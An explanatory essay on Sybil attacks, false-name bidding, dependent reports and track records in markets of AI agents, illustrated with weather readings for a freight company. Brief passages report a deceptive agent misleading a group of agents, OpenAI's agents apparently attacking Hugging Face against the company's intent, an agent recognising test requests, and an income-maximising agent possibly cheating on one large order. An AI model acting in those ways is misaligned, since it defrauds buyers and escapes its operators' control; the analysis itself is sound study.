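A fixed entry requirement is likely to be too demanding for honest newcomers in quiet periods or too weak during an attack. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, by Gupta, Saia and Young, proposes a system called Ergo that adjusts the requirement automatically, an approach known as adaptive resource burning. Newcomers must solve puzzles to join, and the puzzles become harder when many identities arrive together.

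Ergo estimates how often honest newcomers join. In the time one honest newcomer would normally take to arrive, the first identity to join must solve a puzzle of difficulty 1, the next a puzzle of difficulty 2, and so on. An attacker that adds 100 fakes in that time must do 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050, units of work. An honest newcomer who arrives just after them must do 101. The attacker's work grows with the square of the number of fakes, while the newcomer's grows only in proportion to it.

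Fakes could still build up slowly, so Ergo also runs a purge whenever arrivals and departures add up to about one eleventh of the membership. All identities must then solve an easy puzzle at the same time, as in Douceur's test, or leave.

Gupta and colleagues prove that fakes almost certainly stay below one sixth of all identities, as long as the attacker can solve at most one eighteenth of the puzzles in a purge. Honest members spend at a rate of order √(T(J + 1)) + J, where T is the attacker's spending rate and J is the rate at which honest identities join. During a large attack, a hundredfold increase in the attacker's spending therefore raises honest members' spending only about tenfold.

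Researchers tested Ergo in simulations of four networks, using recorded arrivals and departures from Bitcoin and statistical models of BitTorrent, Ethereum and Gnutella. In the largest attacks, honest members did up to about 100 times less work than under earlier puzzle-based defences. The reduction was up to 1,000 times when the researchers added a program to detect fake identities, which they assumed to be right 98 per cent of the time. The theoretical bounds are much looser than these results. For example, the proof allows the estimate of the honest arrival rate to be wrong by a factor of several hundred, but in the simulations it was always within a factor of about ten of the true rate.

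Ergo would suit a weather market less well than the networks it was designed for. An operator with a data centre could easily have more than one eighteenth of the computing power in a market of small servers. The limit of one sixth on the share of fakes is also meant for voting systems, where a minority of fakes can't decide the result. In a market of 1,000 identities, that limit would allow 166 fakes, but 56 fake customers were enough to raise D's score above C's under the beta formula.

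### The price of one identity and the price of an attack

An attack that uses many identities can be expensive even if each identity is cheap. If an operator needs k fakes for a fraud that earns G, each fake must cost at least G/k to make the fraud unprofitable. In the public registry, D needed 40 top ratings to reach a score of 90. If that score enables a $50 fraud and each rating must come from a different identity, an identity must cost at least $50/40, or $1.25.

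But the operator can reuse its fake identities. If the same 40 identities promote five dishonest sellers and each seller takes $50, the minimum price rises to $6.25 per identity. It rises much further when a seller has few honest ratings. The typical agent in the registry needed only one top rating to reach 90, so an identity would have to cost $50 to prevent the same $50 fraud.

Whitewashing also needs only one new identity. If that identity cost $1.25, D's operator would still profit by cheating a customer of $10 and coming back under a new name. Yet $1.25 is already too much for an honest customer who wants to review a nine-cent reading. A market could charge sellers more than reviewers for an identity, since only sellers can take money from buyers. This would work only if the cheaper reviewer identities could not also be used to sell.

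A market can also change how many fakes an attack requires. If it computes D's score as the maximum flow from the buyer, no number of fakes can raise that score, so the price of a fake doesn't matter for this attack.

### Rules under which extra names bring no gain

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using extra names, even when names are free. In *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (2004), Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied the problem for auctions where people can bid on combinations of items as well as on single ones.

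A common design is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. It gives the items to the bidders whose bids have the highest total value, and each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because it took part. When each bidder has only one identity, no bidder can do better than bidding what the items are worth to it.

Suppose a computing firm auctions two one-hour slots on a forecasting machine, and two bidders each need both slots. The first bids $8 for the pair. The second values the pair at $7. If the second bids honestly under one name, the first wins and pays $7.

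The other bidder instead enters as X and Y, and each name bids $7 for one slot. The two bids add up to $14, so they beat the rival's $8. The auctioneer then works out what X should pay:

- Without X, the best result for the others would be worth $8, with both slots going to the rival.
- With X in the auction, the others get $7, because Y wins one slot and the rival gets nothing.
- X therefore pays 8 − 7, or $1.

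Y also pays $1 by the same calculation. The bidder gets both slots for $2 and gains $5 (7 − 2). The computing firm receives $2 instead of $7, and the slots go to the party that values them less. If X and Y had each bid $8, they would have paid nothing.

This trick works only in some VCG auctions. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2006) prove in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* that false names bring no gain if the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular, meaning that an extra item never becomes worth more to them as they get more items. The rival's valuation breaks this condition because one slot is worth nothing to it and the second adds $8. The auction is therefore safer for goods that can replace one another than for goods that people need together. The other bidders' combined valuation may break the condition even if each bidder's own valuation meets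 it.

The firm could avoid the problem by selling both slots as a single lot at the second-highest bid. An extra name would then be useless, because its bid could only raise the price its owner pays. But the firm could no longer split the slots between customers, even when that would create the most value. If two small customers each valued one slot at $5, splitting the slots would create $10 of value, but the rival would win both with its bid of $8.

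A fixed price per reading is also false-name-proof, since a buyer pays the same for each reading whether it uses one name or a thousand. A free trial for new customers would remove this property, because the buyer could claim a trial under each name.

When names are free to abandon, a bidder can also enter an auction under several names and withdraw some of them after the auctioneer has set the winners and payments. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) studies this problem, which is harder to prevent than ordinary false-name bidding. An auctioneer could require a deposit with every bid, but then names would no longer be free.

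### Rich attackers, small operators and second-hand names

Prices deter attackers who want to make money. A competitor that wants to drive C out of business, or a government that wants to delay ships, may be willing to pay to cause damage. A budget of $1 million buys 800,000 identities at $1.25 each. A limit that holds for any number of fakes, such as the one in AgentValve, is more useful against such an attacker than a higher price.

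Higher prices also exclude honest operators. A provider would need 117 average payments of nine cents to earn back an entry fee of $10.53, even if it had no other costs. The fee would exceed the total income of more than two thirds of the seller addresses that Ling and colleagues found on Base. Many of those sellers may be inactive or fake, but some are probably honest newcomers. A small operator can afford dues more easily because it can pay them out of its sales. A bond costs less in the end, but the operator must have the $100 upfront.

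A cheat may also avoid the official price of a new identity by buying a used one. If someone offers a used name for $4, a new identity effectively costs $4. An operator with a profitable reputation would not sell so cheaply, but one that is closing down might, and ERC-8004 identities are transferable. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which such sales help, because owners who can sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. A market could require a transferred identity to build a new record, but the old owner could avoid this by secretly handing over the private key.

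Renting has the same effect for a shorter time, and a thief pays nothing. If someone steals C's key and sells false readings, slashing takes the bond of C's operator. A higher bond would increase the operator's loss. Better remedies are protecting the key and revoking it quickly if it is stolen.

The gain from fraud can also exceed any fixed entry fee. A fee of $10.53 deters a single $10 fraud. But if D sells an invented reading to 1,000 buyers at nine cents each before the first bad rating appears, it collects $90. Raising the fee to deter this would exclude still more honest providers. The market could instead limit each new identity to $10 of unrated orders. With a thousand identities, D's operator could then take $10,000 but would pay $10,530 in fees. AgentValve's fee for new providers works on the same principle.

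## When many agents agree but share one source

Entry fees and limits on trust restrict what one party can do with many identities, but they don't help when the identities are real. Suppose the freight company asks ten weather agents whether the harbour wind is below 15 metres per second. Verified companies with different owners run the agents, and all ten answer yes. If every agent took its figure from the same station, and a warehouse shelters that station's gauge, all ten answers rely on one measurement that is too low.

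Conversely, one operator may run two copies of the same model and connect them to gauges on opposite sides of the harbour. These agents share an operator, but they give the buyer two separate measurements.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls an original source of information from which reports derive an "evidence root". The ten companies share one root, and the two copies have two.

### Reports that add nothing

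Bara calls a further report redundant, or an "epistemic Sybil extension", if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

- Θ (theta) is the unknown fact, such as whether the wind is below 15 metres per second.
- R is the set of reports that the buyer has already admitted.
- Z is the further report.
- I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The vertical bar means "given".

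The equation therefore means that a buyer that already has R learns nothing about Θ from Z. If the buyer reasons correctly, reading Z doesn't change the probabilities it assigns to the values of Θ.

A translation, a summary or a long new argument can be redundant, whoever sends it. This can happen without dishonesty, since an agent may simply pass on what it has read. Whether a report is redundant also depends on what the buyer already knows. If provider B forwards C's reading, B's report is redundant for a buyer who already has that reading, but useful to one who doesn't.

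### Why content cannot reveal origin

Suppose the freight company initially considers safe and unsafe winds equally likely and knows that each provider's report is right 70 per cent of the time. C and E both report that the wind is safe.

- If E copied C, there is only one observation, so the probability of a safe wind is 0.70.
- If E measured the wind separately, both reports would say "safe" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 in a safe wind and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in an unsafe one. The probability of a safe wind is then 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845.

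The company receives the same two messages in both cases, so a rule that uses only the messages must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, so the rule must be wrong by at least half of that, about 0.072, in at least one case. Bara proves that choosing the answer at random does not avoid this error on average.

Douceur showed that messages alone can't establish how many parties sent them, and Bara's proof reaches a similar result for observations. No method based on content alone can be right in every case, but content can provide clues. For example, two reports with the same unusual spelling mistake probably have a common source.

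### Retelling creates no evidence

Let E now stand for a piece of original evidence, and Y for any set of reports that agents produce from E alone. Then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

A thousand agents cannot learn more about the wind by discussing a single wind reading than the reading contains. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

Agents that share one source may still add to what the first agent reported. If one agent gives the average wind speed from a station's file and another reports the gusts, the second report adds information. A language model may also draw on its training. An agent told only to reword a reading might correct it because such winds are rare in that harbour. Its report then no longer comes from the shared evidence E alone, and Bara treats the model's parameters as a possible further source of evidence.

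### What dependent reports are worth

Many reports are neither exact copies nor fully independent. Suppose each report's error has variance v, and the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of m reports then has an error variance of v[1 + ρ(m − 1)]/m, whereas the average of k independent reports has v/k. Setting these equal gives the number of independent reports that m dependent ones are worth:

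k = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

| Number of reports | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

As m grows, k approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a million reports are worth less than two independent ones.

The formula comes from survey statistics. *Split the Labor* (2026) applies it to groups of sources that share an author or a document, but has not yet tested this approximation. Bara shows that the formula is exact if the errors are normally distributed with equal variances and equal correlations. When agents' own reading errors are independent, ρ is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the common source.

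Yes-or-no reports follow a slightly different rule. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65 per cent of the time. The result is 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6, while the formula above gives 1.88 and 1.36.

A simpler remedy is to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues gave language models six reports, three from each of two sources, and explained how the reports had arisen. They then asked the models to count only the earliest report from each source. In one set of 744 cases, reports from the same source had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction every time, and their probabilities moved further from the correct ones because they ignored four useful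 reports. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5's results when the reports were independent but helped when they were copies.

### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue. A memo gave one division's revenue directly, another's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to work out the total. True revenue averaged about 500, and each memo's figures were typically off by about 50. Reports based on the same memo therefore shared its error, along with any mistakes the model made.

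A program combined the reports into an estimate and a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. When the program treated all reports as independent, the range contained the true revenue in 94.0 per cent of cases with one report, but in only 26.3 per cent with 32 reports from the same memo. The program narrowed the range as if 32 sources had confirmed the figure, but the extra reports did not reduce the memo's error.

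Bara then kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. Coverage was 0.400 when all 16 reports came from one memo and 0.927 when each had its own. The overconfidence therefore came from treating dependent reports as independent, not from the number of reports.

A program that had data on which reports shared a memo kept coverage at 0.850 or higher. It still fell short of 0.95 because the model tended to make similar mistakes each time it read the same memo, with a correlation of 0.719. Correcting for this correlation raised coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara tried the correction only after seeing the simpler program fall short, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies. With both kinds of shared error included, the correlation between reports was about 0.81, so 32 reports carried about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

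These results come from a preprint by a single author, who used one small model and one kind of artificial document. The overconfidence follows from basic statistics and would probably appear with other models. Its size depends on how strongly the errors are correlated, which could be very different for real wind reports.

### Removing reports that look alike

Bara also tested a filter that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. In 200 cases, four reports came either from one memo or from four, and their explanations had either similar or dissimilar wording. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while changing the number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the filter either merged at least 85 per cent of the pairs it should have kept separate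 or split at least 85 per cent of the pairs it should have merged.

This test was almost impossible for the filter to pass. Bara took the explanations from templates that ignored the reports, so their wording contained no clue to the source. The result illustrates the proof about content well, but it doesn't show how often such filters fail on ordinary text.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used a program to compare 200,000 real news articles and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the genuine copies were news agency stories, articles shared between newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated pieces. The program found 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that language models had reworded.

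Metales and colleagues then measured how many of the people, places and organisations named in a report were missing from an earlier one. This measure separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17 per cent of ordinary articles that shared a source with another article. Comparing content can therefore expose some copying, but a buyer can't conclude that two reports are independent just because a filter finds no match.

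The researchers also showed language models false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one report and 90 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. When a note explained that all three were reprints of one story, it still accepted 82 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 per cent without the note and none with it. Information about origin therefore helps only if the buying agent's model uses it.

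### Different companies, similar mistakes

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer because their models make the same mistakes. This matters little when an agent only passes on a gauge reading, but more when it interprets evidence, for example by deciding from a forecast whether a ship can enter the harbour.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies.

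In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. By the formula for dependent reports, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent. Questions that were hard for every model explained at most about a third of the panels' shortfall in accuracy.

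More recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to judge labels for online products, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them. Even so, the 21 configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models.

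A more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate, however. A panel of 11 leading and small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time. The freight company should therefore use the equivalent number of independent judges to decide how much confidence to add when agents agree, and check the agents' accuracy separately.

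### Limiting the influence of near-copies

Clone-robust weighting accepts that the origin of reports may be unknown and limits how much similar ones can count together. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, developed a version for news feeds. It starts with a measure of distance between posts and gives each post a weight, which is the probability that the feed will show it. The weights must meet these conditions:

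- Every post has a weight above zero.
- Posts in equivalent positions have equal weights.
- Small changes to posts cause only small changes in weight.
- Adding near-copies of a post has almost no effect on the weights of distant posts.

In the simplest version, the system connects posts that are closer than a chosen threshold and treats connected posts as copies if they have the same connections. Each group of copies receives the same total weight, split equally among its posts. The system then averages the weights over a range of thresholds, so that they do not depend on a single one.

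Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on an attacker's total weight that depends on how much its posts differ, but not on how many there are. In a small simulation, an attacker added 20 variants of one message to a feed of 26 posts. With equal weights, the campaign took up nearly half the feed. Clone-robust weighting cut its share to about that of a few independent posts, but also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users.

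A buyer who weights messages by the distance between them could reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose A and B measure the wind with separate gauges and both send "14 m/s". C uses a third gauge and sends a long forecast of 22 metres per second, which D rewrites in completely different words. The table compares the distance-based weights with weights that give each gauge an equal share.

| Provider | Wind speed | Source | Weight by wording | Weight by origin |
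|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 m/s | Own gauge | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| B | 14 m/s | Own gauge | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 22 m/s | Own gauge | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| D | 22 m/s | C's forecast | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Two thirds of the weight supports 22 metres per second if the buyer groups the reports by wording, but 14 if the buyer groups them by origin. Bara's criterion requires the buyer to treat D's report as redundant and A's and B's as separate evidence.

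Clone-robust weighting is instead meant to stop a campaign from filling a feed, and it can do this without knowing where any post came from. Berriaud and colleagues also leave the choice of distance measure open, so a market with reliable records of origin could base distance on those records. A and B would then be far apart even though their messages are identical.

### What a record of origin needs

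*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a record that accompanies a claim from one agent to the next. It contains the claim, whether evidence supports it, the source, the evidence itself, the chain of agents and how many times they have passed the claim on. At each step, a program checks that the agent has kept this information intact. The program compares the agent's output only with the record the agent received, so a false record can also pass.

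For a wind reading, the record should also identify the gauge and the time of measurement, preferably with the station's signature. It should list every other report the agent read and name the model that interpreted them. It must also show whether the agent took the measurement itself or repeated someone else's. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends this distinction after experiments with groups of agents that each held part of the evidence. In those experiments, one deceptive agent with a key piece of evidence could mislead a whole group, and honest agents sometimes kept repeating the false evidence after the deceiver had left. With a complete record, a buyer could discard every report that depended on a discredited reading.

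Even a complete record would not show how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The buyer would have to estimate that from past reports it has checked for accuracy. Two reports based on separate gauges may still share an error, for instance if the same warehouse shelters both gauges.

Providers have reasons to falsify these records. If buyers pay more for independent observations, D can save the cost of a gauge by rewording C's forecast and leaving C out of its list of sources. A station's signature can prove that a reading came from its gauge, but not that D used no other source. D's operator could also create five keys and present them as five stations, which would be a Sybil attack on the evidence roots. Someone would then have to verify that the stations exist. If a market rewards providers for agreeing with one another, copying becomes profitable even when nobody wants to spread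 a false reading.

Honest providers may also want to hide their sources, to protect a supplier's confidentiality or keep a competitor from buying the same data. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could show that two reports share no sources without revealing what those sources are, but leaves the design to future work. Such a proof would cover only the sources the providers had declared.

A buyer that doesn't know where reports came from has to decide which mistake would be worse. Counting ten agreeing agents as one may waste good evidence and keep a ship waiting outside the harbour, while counting them as ten may send the ship into a gale. The freight company could also buy a signed reading from a gauge on the other side of the harbour, and would probably learn more from it than from another ten agents reading the first gauge.

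## What a track record can and cannot show about an AI agent

A signed reading from a second gauge helps the freight company tonight, but to choose a provider for the coming year, the company has to predict how each one will behave, mainly from past conduct. Even if the market has removed the fakes, so that every provider is a separate party and every report about it is true, the company still has to decide how much it can infer from a good record about the next order.

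### Gossip and cooperation

A record affects conduct as well as describing it, because a provider that cheats one buyer may lose others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this incentive works among self-interested agents built on language models. In their main game, agents meet in random pairs, and one agent, the donor, decides whether to help the other, the recipient. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Donors and recipients switch roles in the next round, but the same two agents never meet again, so a recipient can't return the favour. Donors gain from helping only if other agents reward them for it, a mechanism called indirect reciprocity.

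Suppose agents help only those with a clean record, and everyone hears about refusals. A donor that helps pays c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth δb today, where δ is again the discount factor. A donor that refuses saves c but gets no more help. Helping therefore pays if

δb ≥ c

δ ≥ c/b

If help costs 1 and is worth 5, agents need to value the next round only a fifth as much as this one.

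Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can last under this condition if recipients report honestly. Cooperation may also never start, because an agent gains nothing by helping when all the others refuse to help anyone. If the agents know which round is the last, none of them has a reason to help in that round, so none has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

In the experiments, each recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors could read all the messages before deciding. The researchers ran the game five times for each of eight models, with and without gossip.

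| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip helped every model, although the three lowest results varied widely between runs. Replacing each message with a 1 or a 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had been given a shared meaning for the digits. Even with that shared meaning, several models did worse than with written messages.

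Models that reason at length before answering also responded more closely to the incentives. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping even though it left them worse off.

These results are good evidence that reputation can support cooperation among agents, but the game was much simpler than a market. Each agent decided only four times per run whether to donate, and recipients knew at once whether they had received help. In a market, a buyer of wind readings may need a month to discover that they were made up.

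Agents may also not gossip in public. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an agent decides after each encounter whether to gossip and then chooses a single listener, which leaves nothing for a stranger to consult. In the public ERC-8004 registry, agents rarely rate one another, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

### A new model under an old name

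Each agent in Zhu and colleagues' games ran on one model throughout, but in a market, provider C's operator can replace the model, the instructions or the tools overnight and keep the same key and ratings. In their design for general-purpose agent networks, Zhang and colleagues point out that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and do not address code changes.

Suppose C has 36 good reports and 4 bad ones, a score of 0.88 under the beta formula. Its operator then switches to a cheaper model that gets only half the readings right. After 40 more orders, C has 56 good reports and 24 bad ones, and its score has fallen only to 57/82, or 0.70. Every report is true, but half of them describe the model C no longer uses. The score also lags when an update improves an agent, which harms its operator.

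A buyer could count only the latest 20 reports, which would put C at 11/22, or 0.50. But for a provider that succeeds nine times in ten, chance can move the success rate in 20 reports by about 13 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 in 200 reports.

The buyer could also start a new record for each version of the software. The Agent Name Service requires operators to declare a new version after every change, which makes this possible for honest operators. But each update would turn an established provider into a newcomer, so operators would have a reason to hide updates or postpone repairs. Secure hardware can help show which program is running, but that program may call a model that another company hosts and changes.

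A cheaper check is to send C some requests whose answers the freight company already knows. Twenty test readings at nine cents each cost $1.80, and the company can repeat them whenever it suspects a change. It should mix the tests with ordinary orders, since C could otherwise recognise them and answer more carefully.

One can also judge the operator by its record across all its agents and versions. A company that has handled twelve updates well will probably test the thirteenth. However, an operator's good reputation does not guarantee that its agents will behave well. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, against OpenAI's intent.

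The supposed AI agent behind an identity may be a person. According to RNWY, a company that promotes non-transferable identities, an insider posed as the agent BasisOS for nearly a month in 2025 and stole $531,000 from its users. RNWY stands to benefit from this story, but a ban on transfers would not have stopped the fraud because no identity was transferred.

### Buying a good record

ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, makes each agent's identity a token that its owner can sell, and in practice the buyer also gets the agent's reputation. The standard's first draft listed such tokens only as a possible future direction, but a later draft built the identity registry on them. The later draft stores feedback under the agent's number and has no rule that resets or marks it after a transfer. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that a transfer in the deployed version clears the address that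 receives the agent's payments. The ratings have no similar safeguard. Ethernal, which makes blockchain software, explains that reputation belongs to the agent's number and not to its current owner.

In *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent?*, Antoine (2026) imagines a competitor offering $50,000 for an agent that has completed 2,400 jobs. The agent's score would pass to the competitor, but nothing guarantees that the agent would behave as it did before. A developer on Ethereum's forum likewise objected that rated instructions may not produce the same results after a sale.

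Antoine compares three proposed standards that handle a sale differently:

- Under ERC-7857, the buyer also receives the agent's model, memory and settings, which an outside service re-encrypts for the new owner.
- Under ERC-8170, the buyer receives a copy with no reputation, and the seller keeps the original.
- Under ERC-8181, the agent's token sits in an account that the token itself controls. Nobody can sell it, though someone else can gain permission to run the agent.

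The first standard preserves behaviour only until the new owner changes something. The second is safer for customers because a good record never passes to a party that did not earn it. But it also prevents a retiring owner from selling a sound business along with its reputation.

Customers could check the blockchain for transfers and discount ratings that predate them. But some transfers are harmless. An account associated with the platform Execution Market transferred 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses, apparently to deliver them to users. Control can also change without appearing in the ownership record. One Ethereum Improvement Proposal lets an owner tie an agent to another token, and whoever buys that token controls the agent while its registered owner stays the same.

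*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes making identities non-transferable, but an owner could still secretly hand over the private key or sell the whole company.

A sale doesn't necessarily make an agent less trustworthy, because a buyer who paid $50,000 for its good name would lose that investment by cheating. The danger is a buyer who expects to take more than $50,000 before the name becomes worthless.

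### Small orders before a large one

The original owner has the same choice. Suppose provider D earns an honest profit of h in each period, and a customer places an unusually large order worth X. If D fills it honestly, it keeps a share m of the price as profit and goes on earning h in every later period. If it sends invented data, it keeps all of X but never works in this market again. Cheating pays if

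X > mX + δh/(1 − δ)

X > δh / [(1 − δ)(1 − m)]

If D earns $3 a week, δ is 0.99 per week and m is 10 per cent, its future profits are worth 0.99 × 3 / 0.01, or $297 today. Cheating then pays on any order above 297/0.9, or $330. If only half of all frauds become public, D expects to lose half as much and the limit falls to $165, though a bond raises it.

A perfect record on small orders hardly helps a buyer predict whether a provider will cheat later, because a patient cheat fills small orders as well as an honest provider does. Imagine 100 newcomers, of whom 75 are honest and competent, 20 are incompetent and 5 are patient cheats. After a few hundred small orders, the incompetent ones have bad records and the other 80, including the cheats, have good ones. Cheats make up 5 of those 80, or 6.25 per cent, which is slightly higher than the 5 per cent among all newcomers.

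The gossip experiments give some reason to expect capable agents to notice such opportunities. Reasoning models helped when refusing would hurt them later, and mostly stopped when the game had a known end. An agent instructed to maximise its operator's income might likewise decide that cheating on one very large order is worth losing later business. This is an extrapolation from a simple game in which no agent committed fraud.

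The freight company can respond by keeping each order below the limit. It can't see D's profits, but it can estimate them from public sales and leave a wide margin. It could also split a $500 subscription into ten payments of $50, each due after it has checked the previous data. These measures work less well when a ship's safety depends on a forecast, because a competitor of the freight company might pay D far more than the forecast's price to falsify it.

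### Easy work and unfamiliar work

Providers also influence their records by choosing which tasks to accept. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk ones.

Suppose C is right 95 per cent of the time in calm weather and 70 per cent in storms, while E is right 90 per cent of the time in calm weather and 50 per cent in storms. C takes equal numbers of orders in calm weather and in storms, and averages 82.5 per cent. E refuses orders during storms and averages 90 per cent. E has the better overall record, although C is more accurate in both conditions.

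Separate scores would correct this mistake, but each score would rest on fewer reports. Xia and Wang examined when this trade-off is worthwhile. If agents have similar strengths, one overall score is enough. If they differ and have many results in every skill, fully separate scores work well. Between these cases, it helps to keep separate scores but base each one partly on results from related skills. In a simulation with very different agents and one result per agent in each skill, this method cut the average loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107. When the skills were unrelated, it made the choice slightly worse.

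Xia and Wang also analysed published results from AppWorld, a test in which 14 agents carried out 168 tasks in seven apps. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave a success rate of 48.8 per cent. Choosing the best agent for each app raised it to 54.2 per cent. Different agents did best on phone, payment and music tasks.

Some of this gain is probably luck, because Xia and Wang picked the winners and measured their success on the same tasks, about 24 per app. On a harder set with twice as many tasks per app, the gain in average score shrank from 0.041 to 0.010. They attribute the difference to the skills in the harder set being more closely related, but having more tasks would also reduce the gain from luck.

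Borrowing evidence from related skills also lets an attacker rank above an honest specialist after one success at an easy related skill. Borrowing only between skills with similar past results did not prevent this attack, because the attacker had chosen two skills that really were related. Xia and Wang stopped the basic attack by ignoring related skills until an agent has a result in the skill needed.

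An attacker can get past this rule by attempting the required task once, failing, and then completing many easy tasks to hide the failure. Related results count at a tenth of normal weight, so 64 easy successes count as 6.4 and the score is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to win. Two failures defeated the attacker in every test, but the tests stopped at 64 easy successes. By the same formula, 128 would bring the score back to 0.86. The rule raises the number of easy tasks an attacker needs from one to dozens, which may still take little effort for software.

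Under the rule, honest newcomers also get no credit for related work when it would help them most. The study covers only tasks that a program can check. Relying on customers' opinions of translations or summaries would bring back the problems of false reports.

### How someone checked the work

A carefully checked success is also stronger evidence than a superficially checked one. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Each entry records the task, the checking method and its strength, the result, the date and any later dispute.

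In one example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that holds $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92 per cent success rate in automated tests, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners have checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85 per cent of the audits. A single score would favour the first agent, but the security cards favour the second, so the customer could demand a larger bond from the first or reject it.

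The choice is sensible, but 30 audits are not many. If they are a fair sample, the second agent's true success rate could plausibly be between about 70 and 95 per cent. With $10 million at stake, the customer would still want another expert to check the audit.

*AgentReputation* is a conceptual design with no experiments. Chishti and colleagues rank checking methods by strength, with expert review above automated tests, and want stronger checks to count for more. But the ranking doesn't show how many automated tests one expert review should count for. They leave that measurement to future work, along with the question of how an agent with no track record gets its first job.

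### The same agent on different blockchains

If records reflected a lasting quality of each agent, an agent with good ratings on one blockchain should tend to have good ratings on another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* tested this on ERC-8004 agents that declared registrations on more than one chain. Only 629 of the 173,473 agents did so, and even fewer had ratings on both chains being compared.

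| Chains | Agents rated on both | Correlation of scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSC and Base | 159 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Ethereum and Base | 28 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 1 would mean both chains rank the agents in the same order, and 0 would mean the rankings are unrelated. Neither result differs significantly from zero. The comparison between BSC and Base includes 159 agents, which is enough to rule out a strong correlation, but the comparison with 28 agents could miss even a moderate one.

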